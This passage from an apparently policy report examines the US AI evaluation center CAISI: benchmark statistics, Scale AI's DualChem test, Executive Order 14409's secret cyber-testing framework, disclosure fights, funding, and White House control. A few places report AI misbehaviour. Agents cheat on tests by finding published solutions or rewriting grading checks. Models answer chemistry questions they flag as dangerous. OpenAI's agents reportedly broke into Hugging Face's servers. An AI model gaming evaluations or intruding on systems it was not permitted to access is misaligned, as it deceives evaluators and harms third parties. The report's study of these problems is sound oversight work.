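The distinction helps in reading the center's own results. For the 285 challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond, the margins match the formula for a random sample of challenges, so they account for chance in which challenges were included. The margins for ExploitBench are much smaller, even though it has only 41 flaws. The best models gain full control of the program on about half of them and fail on the rest, so a different set of 41 could easily move a score by more than one point. Those margins probably cover only the variation between repeated runs. GLM-5.2's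 ExploitBench score rose from 21% in its own assessment to 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment published six days later, a change well outside the margin of about one point.

A post on the center's NIST research blog discusses cheating, which better statistics can't correct for. An agent cheats when it earns points without doing what the test is meant to measure. It might look up a published solution to a hacking challenge or rewrite the checks that grade its code. The score then overstates its ability, and repeating the test may repeat the error. Evaluators have to read the logs of what the agent did, or have software search them, and close the loopholes they find. This matters a good deal to the center because it relies on public hacking challenges.

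By early December 2026, NIST was also asking for comments on draft practices for uplift studies, which US AISI had recommended in 2024. Comments are due by February 22, 2027. Following an instruction in the AI Action Plan, the center has also published practices for dealing with incidents during training and evaluation. Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented this work in *AI Incident Management* at a NIST workshop in May.

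### A chemistry test from Scale AI

On October 28, 2026, Scale AI, which builds tests and evaluation tools for AI, released a benchmark called DualChem. It was the first product of the company's February 2025 cooperative research agreement with the center. The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

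DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and synthesizing chemicals. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. The questions are ambiguous, because the same procedure could help someone make a medicine or a poison. Earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognize.

Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Scale also compared the models' ratings of how dangerous the questions were with experts' ratings, and found significant variation. The models usually answered a question even when they identified a possible harmful use for it.

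This last result is more troubling than the accuracy scores. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more when the risk was high and the benefit low, and to answer more freely when the risk was low and the benefit high. Her team found no such relationship. If a model can recognize a dangerous question but doesn't change its answer, developers may be able to fix its safeguards without making it any worse at chemistry.

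A score of 67% does not mean that a novice could make a chemical weapon with the model's help. The novice would also need materials and practical skill, and might not be able to tell which third of the answers were wrong.

Scale has kept the questions private so that models can't learn them. Its policy chief, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests in any field the government cared about, but that officials should make the policy decisions. This is a sensible division of labor for a small office, although Scale would profit from more such work. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST also launched a platform with exclusive test data in July, but a different division of NIST runs it.

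### American models in private

Most of the more than 40 evaluations that NIST counted in May 2026 are not public. By then the center had published evaluations of two American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and five Chinese ones. Counting the seven American models used for comparison in the DeepSeek and Kimi reports as separate evaluations would bring the total to only 14.

NIST has not explained how it counts evaluations, so it is hard to say what the others were. The capabilities chart in CAISI's DeepSeek V4 report uses results from 35 models. If each of those counts, the total of 40 could consist largely of ordinary benchmark runs on models that anyone could buy. If NIST counts only full assessments, the center has done a great deal of unpublished work on American models.

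CAISI does publish some results for American models, but as a comparison for Chinese ones. The GLM-5.2 assessment contains scores for Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 with their safeguards switched off. The public versions have those safeguards on, so the companies probably gave CAISI special access. Mythos Preview's ExploitBench score was more than twice GLM-5.2's, but CAISI did not discuss what that score meant for public safety. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview because the model could build sophisticated attacks on its own.

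There are good reasons for treating the two groups differently. American developers share unreleased models voluntarily and might stop if the center published embarrassing results, whereas nobody needs Z.ai's permission to test a model it has already published. The AI Action Plan also instructed CAISI to publish its research on Chinese models, where appropriate, but included no such instruction for American ones. Businesses also need the information. In a letter released by his office, Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, valued the DeepSeek work because it helps companies "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

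But the same businesses use American models much more and would benefit from knowing how easily an attacker can hijack those. There is also less reason to keep results secret once the developer has fixed the flaw or replaced the model. The 2024 reports on Sonnet and o1 came out within weeks of the models' release and included unflattering results. Even so, both companies kept working with the center.

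The pattern shows that the government has been more willing to publish bad news about Chinese models than about American ones, even before press reports in 2026 that the White House had reined in the center. It does not prove that the center spends most of its time on China, since most of its unpublished work may well concern American models. Committing to benchmarks in advance keeps an evaluator from choosing only the tests a model will fail, but the center has made no similar commitment about which models it will report on.

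## What does the White House testing framework of 2026 add?

While the center was signing its new agreements in May 2026, the White House was planning its own testing arrangement. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (EO 14409), which directed the intelligence and cybersecurity agencies to identify AI models that are dangerously good at hacking. It also invited developers to let the government examine those models before anyone else, but did not require any developer to take part. The order added a secret test, an official label for models that score high enough, and a period in which only selected organizations can use those models.

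### Why the administration changed course

The main cause was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too good at hacking for general release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes it as the first model to trigger panic. The article also reports that by early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview's abilities and Chinese developers were racing to catch up.

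A model that can break into computers poses a near-term threat to the government's own networks. That threat is harder for a skeptical official to dismiss as speculation than many earlier warnings about AI. The model is also useful to defenders, because a bank or agency with early access can find and fix flaws in its own software before attackers have anything comparable. An administration that disliked regulation could therefore support early access as a cybersecurity measure without accepting the wider case for AI safety.

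The government also wanted to use the technology itself. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" around March, effectively blacklisting the company, but by late April the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies use new Anthropic models.

Officials considered stronger measures than the ones Trump signed. ONCD, the White House's cyber office, was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of the AI that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Officials also considered a formal government review of every new model. The order follows the approach of some officials who wanted the government to get new models first but have no power to block them. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* mentions an earlier draft that reportedly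 gave the government 90 days with a model instead of 30. Trump postponed the signing in May after technology leaders had assembled at the White House for the ceremony, according to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*.

The leading developers cooperated, partly to avoid "more draconian steps", people at the companies told Axios. They also wanted to get their tools to cyber defenders quickly. The administration kept objecting to regulation. Trump rejected "overly burdensome regulation" in the order, and Starks (2026) reports in *National cyber director* that ONCD head Sean Cairncross was still warning against overregulation in October.

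### One model's path through the order

Suppose an American developer has nearly finished a model that is unusually good at hacking and does not plan to publish its weights. Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), describes what happens if the developer cooperates.

The process starts with a classified set of benchmarks, which Trump told three agencies to build within 60 days: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic spying and codebreaking agency; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The benchmarks measure only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could help someone grow a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify, although biosecurity is one of CAISI's subjects.

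A developer may refuse to submit its model for measurement. The order contains no penalty for refusing, and the agencies would then have to wait for the release and test the model as customers. The threshold is also secret, which is a problem for developers that want to cooperate. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not know in advance whether its model is above the threshold, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out.

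A model that passes the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", but the order is unclear about who decides this. It directs the agencies to "determine the threshold" for the label, then assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. Read literally, the NSA director sets the threshold, but the order doesn't specify who applies it to each model. Most commentators think the director does both, and it would be strange for anyone else to apply a secret NSA standard.

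The developer can't veto the label, and the order provides no way to appeal it. But the label has no legal effect under the order, so a developer that disagrees can carry on as before.

Next, the developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". That release may come well before the public one, although news reports often describe the period as the 30 days before public release. The order sets no minimum period of access and does not name the agency that receives the model. It makes access subject to requirements for confidentiality, security against outsiders and insiders, and protection of intellectual property, as well as limits on use.

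Those limits on use matter because the government is a potential customer for the models it tests. Three days after the order, Trump signed a national security memorandum directing officials to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A model that finds unknown flaws in foreign software would interest an intelligence agency for reasons unrelated to safety.

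The developer may refuse access or hold out for better terms. If it refuses, the government can't examine the model before launch or warn the company about problems it finds. The other consequences are informal. One person familiar with the discussions told Axios that companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces". Ropes & Gray also expects that voluntary frameworks with wide participation will tend to become standards of care. In a lawsuit over a cyberattack, for example, the victim's lawyers could ask why the developer had skipped a review that its competitors accepted.

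Trusted partners get access to the model after the government does. The developer and the government select them together, and the stated purposes are to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of infrastructure operators that might use covered models. It has no criteria for choosing partners and no limit on how long their early access lasts. A developer can refuse to involve the government and pick its own early users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

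The order gives no agency a role in the last step, general release. Section 3(c) rules out reading the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Even if the NSA concluded that the model was too dangerous to sell, the order would not let it delay the release.

The government has other powers, though. On June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to two models. The department lifted the controls by the end of the month, but one of the models was at first available again only to trusted partners, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). The nonprofit also alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit distribution of its newest models to government-vetted partners. A developer that knows this history may find the framework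 harder to refuse than its text suggests.

### The center, the NSA and the TRAINS taskforce

The order does not mention the center. Trump told the lead agencies to consult the commerce secretary "through the Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology", so the center contributes only if NIST's director asks it to. Under the order, it could write many of the benchmark questions or none.

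That was a demotion for the center, because the government already had a taskforce for testing models across agencies, and the center had been named its chair. NIST announced this group, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, in November 2024, when the center was still called US AISI. Its first members included the Defense Department and the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, Homeland Security and CISA, and the National Institutes of Health. They were to work together to develop new evaluation methods, assess risks and red-team models.

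| | TRAINS, November 2024 | EO 14409, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In charge | US AISI | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with the threshold left to the NSA's director |
| Commerce Department's part | Chair, through US AISI | Consulted, through NIST |
| Risks | Nuclear, radiological, chemical, biological, cyber, infrastructure, conventional military | Cyber |
| Access to unreleased models | Through the center's agreements with developers | Through a separate voluntary framework, for up to 30 days |
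| Official label for risky models | None | "Covered frontier model" |
| Part in choosing early users | None | Selects trusted partners with the developer |

The order moved the main decision from a civilian science agency to an intelligence agency. The government could already get the NSA's expertise without the order. In 2024, NSA specialists read the logs of o1's hacking attempts in a test that US AISI ran.

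A reasonable argument for giving this work to the NSA is that it knows more than NIST about real attacks, and much of what it knows is secret. But CAISI has years of experience with the developers and can examine biological and chemical risks at the same time. According to Gizmodo's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

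The same report said that Cairncross was among the officials who had told the center to pause its public reports while the agencies carried out the order. The center was expected to keep evaluating models internally. It still published its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, in mid-July, so the pause either didn't cover every report or had ended by then.

ONCD also has more influence than the order suggests. Under the order, it is one of several offices that the lead agencies consult, but it has received developers' customer lists, asked two companies to keep new models from UK AISI, and answered on behalf of three other agencies in the lawsuit over the framework. By November, CAISI officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

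### The framework of August 2026

The agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework, and on August 3 a White House official announced that they had met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials went over the final version with invited companies but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies have had to work largely from memory.

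Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who attended those meetings or heard about them, whose accounts appear in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4. The framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review, with no single agency in charge.

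This definition doesn't quite match the order's, which depends on a classified measure of hacking ability. "National security risks" could also include help with biological weapons. The two may work together, with developers using the loose definition to decide when to approach the government and the classified threshold then determining whether a model qualifies. One source summarized the loose definition for Axios as the government telling companies "you know what I mean", and if the two do work this way, it leaves a lot to the developer's judgment.

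At the August 4 meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing later versions would avoid the trouble US AISI had with its early version of o1, but it would leave less time to fix serious problems, since the company may already have planned its launch around the finished model.

The framework's largest gap in coverage is its exclusion of open models. Nobody can recall an open model, so the case for reviewing it before release is stronger than for a closed one. A developer could avoid review by releasing its model openly, which is the riskier choice. Few would do so for that reason alone, because they would be giving away the product, but the framework doesn't cover the models that companies already choose to publish.

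The exclusion is easier to understand as industrial policy. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models". Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, argued that a voluntary framework was the wrong tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3, whose developers have no reason to seek Washington's approval. He is right about Chinese developers, but his argument doesn't explain why the framework leaves out American open models.

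According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9, the final version also lacked a process for companies to report incidents publicly, although OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face weeks before officials finished it. Five weeks after the meeting, people involved still had basic questions, such as how a developer should approach the government and who would review its model.

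### The dispute over disclosure

Trump had required secrecy for the benchmarks but not for the framework, and many observers expected to read it. But the White House decided not to publish it. An official told Axios that just because things were unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The decision drew criticism from several sides. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" in Fortune (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favors light regulation, saw a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and predicted that it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy.

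Thierer's term "licensing" is too strong for the order's text, since a developer can release a model without anyone's permission. But his suspicion is hard to test because the framework is secret. Publishing the framework would show whether officials had added conditions that are not in the order.

Secrecy could also undermine the program's aims. Semafor reported that companies that officials had not briefed might stay out because they didn't know what they would be agreeing to. Open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A large company that has seen the terms can plan its next launch around them, while a small competitor has to guess what they are.

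On August 7 the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). On September 1 it sued ONCD, the White House science office, the Treasury and part of the Commerce Department. Its request covered the framework's text, the identity of the trusted partners, the program's legal authority, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House had set up under another part of the order. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

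In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of October 30, ONCD claimed that every record it had found was exempt. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the letter and its index, which describes 30 records totaling 60 pages:

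- the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31
- a seven-page draft of the executive order dated May 24, which the government cited as its record on legal authority
- 28 messages to AI developers, dated June 25 to September 17, identifying trusted partners that could use a covered model before release.

This short index shows that the government was already naming trusted partners five weeks before it finished the framework. ONCD said it withheld the messages partly because the names came from confidential customer lists it had received. Apparently, developers told the government who their customers were, and the government told them which ones could have early access. That looks more like approval than the joint selection described in the order, although the messages may leave out earlier discussions.

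The government's grounds for withholding the framework are open to question. It cited FOIA's exemption for properly classified information, among others, and warned of "grave damage to national security". But in August the White House had treated the framework as unclassified. Agencies can sometimes classify a document after someone requests it, so the two positions don't necessarily conflict, but the government should explain the difference. It also cited an exemption for privileged internal discussions, which fits a draft order better than a finished document that officials had already shown to companies. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of early November.

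### The case for secrecy

Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. The benchmark questions, like the center's private ones, would be of little use if developers could train on them. They may also involve unpatched flaws or attack methods that the NSA uses. If the threshold were published, foreign governments would learn what level of attack worries the US government, and a developer that wanted to avoid the label could tune its model to score just below the threshold.

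The names of trusted partners are sensitive too. A thief who wanted an unreleased hacking model might find it easier to break into a small utility that has access to it than into Anthropic or OpenAI. The names are also commercially valuable because they reveal some of each developer's customers.

These arguments are much weaker for the rest of the framework. An attacker gains little from knowing which office a developer should contact, how long a review usually takes, or how a company can dispute the result. The government could black out the storage arrangements and publish the rest. If officials fear that a published procedure would soon be out of date, they could mark it as a draft, as NIST does with its guidance.

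A Semafor columnist had a more relaxed explanation, that there "isn't a ball to hide yet" because methods for evaluating these models are still so immature. This may well be true, and it would fit the basic questions companies were still asking in September. But an unfinished process is a reason to let more people comment on it, especially when the government already uses it to decide who gets a model.

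### One official with two jobs

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu accepts that the assessment should be classified but argues that the NSA's director should not both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. No outside expert checks the agency's work, so nobody can catch its mistakes.

The center's record supports the worry about mistakes. Readers could spot the conflicting hacking scores in the o1 report only because the two institutes published it. If the NSA made a similar error in scoring a model near its threshold, a dangerous model might be released without a review, or a harmless one might be kept in a secure facility for a month. Few people outside the government would have the information to object.

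Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These private or university organizations, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term research for the government. Several already have secure facilities and staff who work on AI and cybersecurity. Because their outside work is restricted, they do not depend on AI developers for money and have no stake in whether a model gets the label. The assessors would check the evidence, and officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The government uses a similar procedure, called FedRAMP, to approve cloud computing services for its agencies.

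The proposal would make the assessors independent of the companies, but less so of the government. The Defense Department sponsors the research centers on Liu's list, and one of them, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, works for the NSA itself. An assessor may hesitate to contradict the agency that funds it. A second technical opinion is still better than none, particularly if the assessors can put their disagreements in writing and Congress's intelligence committees can read them.

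An extra assessor also takes time, and the review can last at most 30 days. Liu considers the added burden manageable because the organizations already have contracts and facilities. That seems right if they check the benchmark and the threshold in advance, but less so if they have to repeat the tests on every model.

Liu wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. A hospital network, for instance, might qualify because it runs systems that patients depend on and has staff who can repair the flaws a model finds. This would be the easier of the two reforms to adopt, since the criteria need not reveal any partner's name or anything about the benchmarks. A company that failed to get access could find out what it lacked, and officials would have a harder time rewarding a favored firm or punishing a critic without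 anyone noticing.

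## Does the center have the money, staff and independence to do its job?

EO 14409 gave classified cyber testing to other agencies, but the center kept its agreements with developers, its six tasks and its share of the work in the AI Action Plan. It does this work on $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. In 2026 the center also lost two directors between April and July, and White House officials told it to stop publishing its assessments and became increasingly involved in running it.

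### Money and staff

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article, puts the center's funding for the year higher, at about $15 million. That includes $10 million appropriated by Congress and part of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies. Because the loan runs out after two years, it is a poor basis for hiring permanent scientists. Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at "almost six times" the center's, while AP puts it at eight times. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year, so the two accounts disagree only about whether to count the loan.

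The number of staff is harder to establish. Rob Reich remembered being roughly the fifth person at the institute in April 2024. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) reports that the staff had escaped the DOGE cuts by March 2025 because members of Congress objected, much of the technology industry supported the office, and the staff had technical expertise. Musk had an interest in both DOGE and the institute, since his company xAI had signed an agreement to work with the institute more than a year before NIST announced one with the company.

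Transformer reported that UK AISI had more than three times the center's staff by July 2026. AP mentioned departures from the center but did not say how many. The exact headcount is unclear. UK AISI's advantage in funding is larger than its advantage in staff, so it probably also has more to spend per employee on computing and outside research.

### What an evaluation takes

The assessment of GLM-5.2, which CAISI finished 22 days after the model's release, gives some idea of the work involved. Staff downloaded the weights and ran the model on the center's own cloud servers, using three types of advanced Nvidia chip. They ran nine capability benchmarks, including one with 489 software problems and another with 285 hacking challenges, as well as separate tests of hijacking and safeguards. They also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set the model up properly. The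 center had built several of the tests itself, which took additional work before the model's release.

The computing for a single test is affordable. According to NIST, Kimi K3 had ten attempts at the simulated company network in the joint assessment and could use up to 100 million tokens on each. That is at most a billion tokens, which would cost $5,000 at an illustrative price of $5 per million. Each additional benchmark, repeated run and comparison model adds to the cost. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* estimates that a laboratory that evaluates existing models would need millions of dollars' worth of computing a year, depending on its size.

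Staff are likely to cost more than computing, and the government has trouble competing for them. According to the same proposal, new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap that covers nearly all federal workers, and senior researchers earn five times the cap or more. Some also own shares in their employers, which makes them harder to hire.

The proposal cites the Software Engineering Institute as a comparison. It has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million, or roughly $186,000 per person with all costs included. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 54 people. If the center spent $3 million of that on extra computing, the remaining $7 million would pay for about 38.

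That is not much for an office that has agreements with five American developers, follows Chinese ones, writes standards and advises other agencies, though it would be enough for a respectable testing office. Shortages would probably first affect long, labor-intensive work such as uplift studies, or testing when several companies finish new models in the same month.

There is some evidence that the British institute gets more done than the center. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered, and none that the center did. The comparison may be unfair to the center, because companies might have to leave out classified findings. OpenAI did credit the center with finding two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent in 2025. Transformer also notes that the center is widely thought to have some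 of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the difference.

### The directors of 2026

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as director on Monday, April 20, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to anonymous sources in a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which had fought bitterly with the administration.

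The Commerce Department's version was milder. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), Burns was still going through onboarding when the department chose someone else, and an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. The accounts conflict on who made the decision, but less on whether Burns had started, since people often do onboarding paperwork in their first week. AP later reported that the center's director was "hired and then fired within days", which is closer to the Post's version.

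A director who comes from a company whose models the center tests raises a reasonable concern about conflicts of interest, particularly if he still owns shares in the company. The usual remedies are to sell the shares and stay out of decisions about the former employer. But Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, which is a different objection. If having worked for a company the administration dislikes disqualifies candidates, the center loses access to some of the few people who know how to test frontier models.

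The department's second choice was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned after about three months, and the department confirmed his departure on July 20. It gave no reason, according to *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026). A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. That would explain Fall's early departure, but the department still had no successor ready.

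Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had taken charge of the much larger agency around the center only on June 30. He then became the center's acting director as well. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but it had still not filled the post when AP published its story on November 8. By then Raman had held both jobs for more than three months. A temporary head with another full-time job is probably in a weak position to recruit scientists or argue with the White House.

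### The halt to public reports

In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the section of its website on the new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation, according to Transformer. On June 9 Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had directed the center to pause its public reports on models. The directive came as concern grew that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's summary.

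Two members of Congress asked about the halt. Senator Budd wrote to the White House in June (Office of Senator Budd). Representative Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick in August (Khanna, 2026). AP dates Congress's questions to August, overlooking Budd's June letter.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1 | CAISI publishes its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
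| June 9 | The Wall Street Journal reports the halt |
| June 16 | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 |
| June 26 | Budd asks the White House to let the center publish |
| July 8 | CAISI finishes its assessment of GLM-5.2 |
| July 17 | CAISI publishes that assessment |
| July 23 | The center and UK AISI publish their assessment of Kimi K3 |
| August 13 | Khanna asks Lutnick to justify the halt |
| September 17 | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3 |
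| November 8 | AP reports that the center "has stopped publishing its research" |

AP's statement is therefore wrong if it means all research. For Chinese models, the halt ended no later than July 17. The halt is barely visible in the publication record, because the 11 weeks between the DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 reports were shorter than the previous gap, from December to May. The center then published three assessments in two months, its fastest pace for Chinese models. NIST's list of the center's work also includes new guidance from the fall.

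It is unclear whether the halt still covers American models. The center has published no report devoted to an American model since June, but it had published none in the previous 18 months either, so the lack of reports doesn't show whether a ban remains. Officials have not banned every American result, because the GLM-5.2 report includes American scores for comparison. Most likely, they let the center resume publishing on Chinese models and kept control over reports about American ones. The exact terms of the directive are not public, so this is a guess based on what the center has published.

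Budd, a Republican, supported the NSA's new role but asked that the center publish its research "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers. He addressed the letter to Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios at the White House and only copied in Lutnick, the cabinet secretary formally in charge of the center.

Khanna complained that the center's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which the AI Action Plan had told it to study. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on the subject, although both 2025 reports on Chinese models did. The plan allowed officials not to publish such findings, and a small staff with three weeks might reasonably put hacking first. Khanna also cited public reporting that the White House had ousted Fall, while the department said Fall had resigned.

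Political delay was a problem well before June 2026. A former State Department official who led its AI diplomacy wrote in Just Security that the center tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results then stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive. CAISI did not publish an evaluation of R1 until that September. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared one week after that model's release, though it covered only hacking. The testers can evidently work quickly, so more money alone would not have made the R1 results public sooner.

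When the center doesn't publish its findings, the companies it tests can describe them instead. After the export controls of June, Anthropic announced that the center's researchers had tested its safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", as Mitchell reported in July. That may well be accurate, but NIST's list includes no report on those tests, so the public had to rely on Anthropic's account.

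### Control from the White House

On October 12, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials, whose names were not public, from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to Reuters' summary, a White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI.

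A senior Commerce official added that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to co-manage the center. That would have been around April, when Burns lost his job. If the official is right, Cairncross was already one of the center's managers when he told it to stop publishing, and the October plan would make an existing arrangement more formal.

AP reported in November, citing two former government officials, that the White House had recently asked the center's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. It is unclear whether this was a looser version of the October plan or a separate request.

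The center has never had legal independence, although AP describes it as "an independent division of the Commerce Department". The president can fire the commerce secretary, who could already overrule the center's staff. The center did have some distance from the president's advisers, and managers at NIST whose reputation depends on sound measurement. Both protections rest on custom, and moving the senior staff to the White House would weaken them.

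Critics of the move told AP that the White House might politicize decisions about dangers such as bioweapons and might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. Others thought being closer to Trump could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

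The events of June support the argument about prominence. The center played only a marginal part in the decision to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Transformer, although it seems to have tested the model involved a few days before Anthropic took it offline. Fall received a briefing on the model's abilities and later held technical meetings with the company. But the outcome depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet secretaries and business leaders, and the center's independence matters little if the people making the decision do not use its test results.

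Britain's testing body, UK AISI, is close to the head of government and still publishes. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the interim director it appointed in September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The case for the American plan is weaker because it would take three senior people out of a small office and place them partly under an official who had ordered that office to stop publishing. The hoped-for money had also not arrived by November, when AP still reported the center's allocation as $10 million. A public rule could require the center to release its findings within a set time after a model's launch or explain in writing why it had not. This would make it harder to suppress findings quietly while leaving room for close cooperation.

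### Proposals for more capacity

OpenAI called for a stronger center in early June, according to Gizmodo. Companies have less reason to oppose funding for this center than for most inspectors, because it cannot penalize them and a larger staff could finish its tests sooner. Bills and drafts in Congress would raise the center's funding to $20 million or $100 million. The higher amount would put its funding slightly ahead of UK AISI's.

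The Federation of American Scientists proposes creating a National AI Laboratory to work alongside the center. It would be a federally funded research and development center, the type of organization that Mingyan Liu thinks should check the NSA's assessments. It would work under contract to the Commerce Department and could pay more than the civil service allows. The laboratory would develop evaluation methods and test models, while the center would coordinate standards and supervise the laboratory's work. The federation also expects the freedom to publish to attract researchers, since some have left industry for lower-paid university jobs to get it.

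The Federation considers a pilot and a full version. The pilot, with dozens of researchers, would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, which is already more than the center receives. The full version would be closer in size to the Software Engineering Institute.

This would be a good way to solve the pay problem, but it would be slow. Recent organizations of this kind took about 18 months to set up after the first announcement, and several generations of models could appear in that time. The Commerce Department would also have to show that it had enough expertise of its own to judge the laboratory's work, so it could not let the center decline in the meantime.

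The laboratory would be only partly independent. In the arrangement the Federation favors, the government sets the research goals and the laboratory decides how to reach them. The Energy Department's laboratories have struggled to maintain that division, and closer oversight led to complaints of micromanagement. Officials could also withhold the laboratory's reports, as they did the center's, unless its contract guaranteed the right to publish.

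The Federation also discusses a nonprofit NIST Foundation that could raise private money and run fellowships, but concedes that a foundation could not provide steady funding on the scale required. Donations from AI companies would also create a conflict of interest if the money went toward testing their models.

Some lawmakers have discussed moving the center to the Energy, State or War Department, according to Transformer, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety. The Energy Department is the strongest candidate because it has national security laboratories and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. But a move would not make the center independent of the White House, since the president appoints the heads of all three departments.

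## Does voluntary testing change what companies do?

More money and more freedom to publish would help the center find problems, but developers could still ignore its findings. Supporters of voluntary testing expect companies to respond anyway. There are now enough cases to check whether they do, although much of what happened in the most important one is secret.

### The argument for voluntary testing

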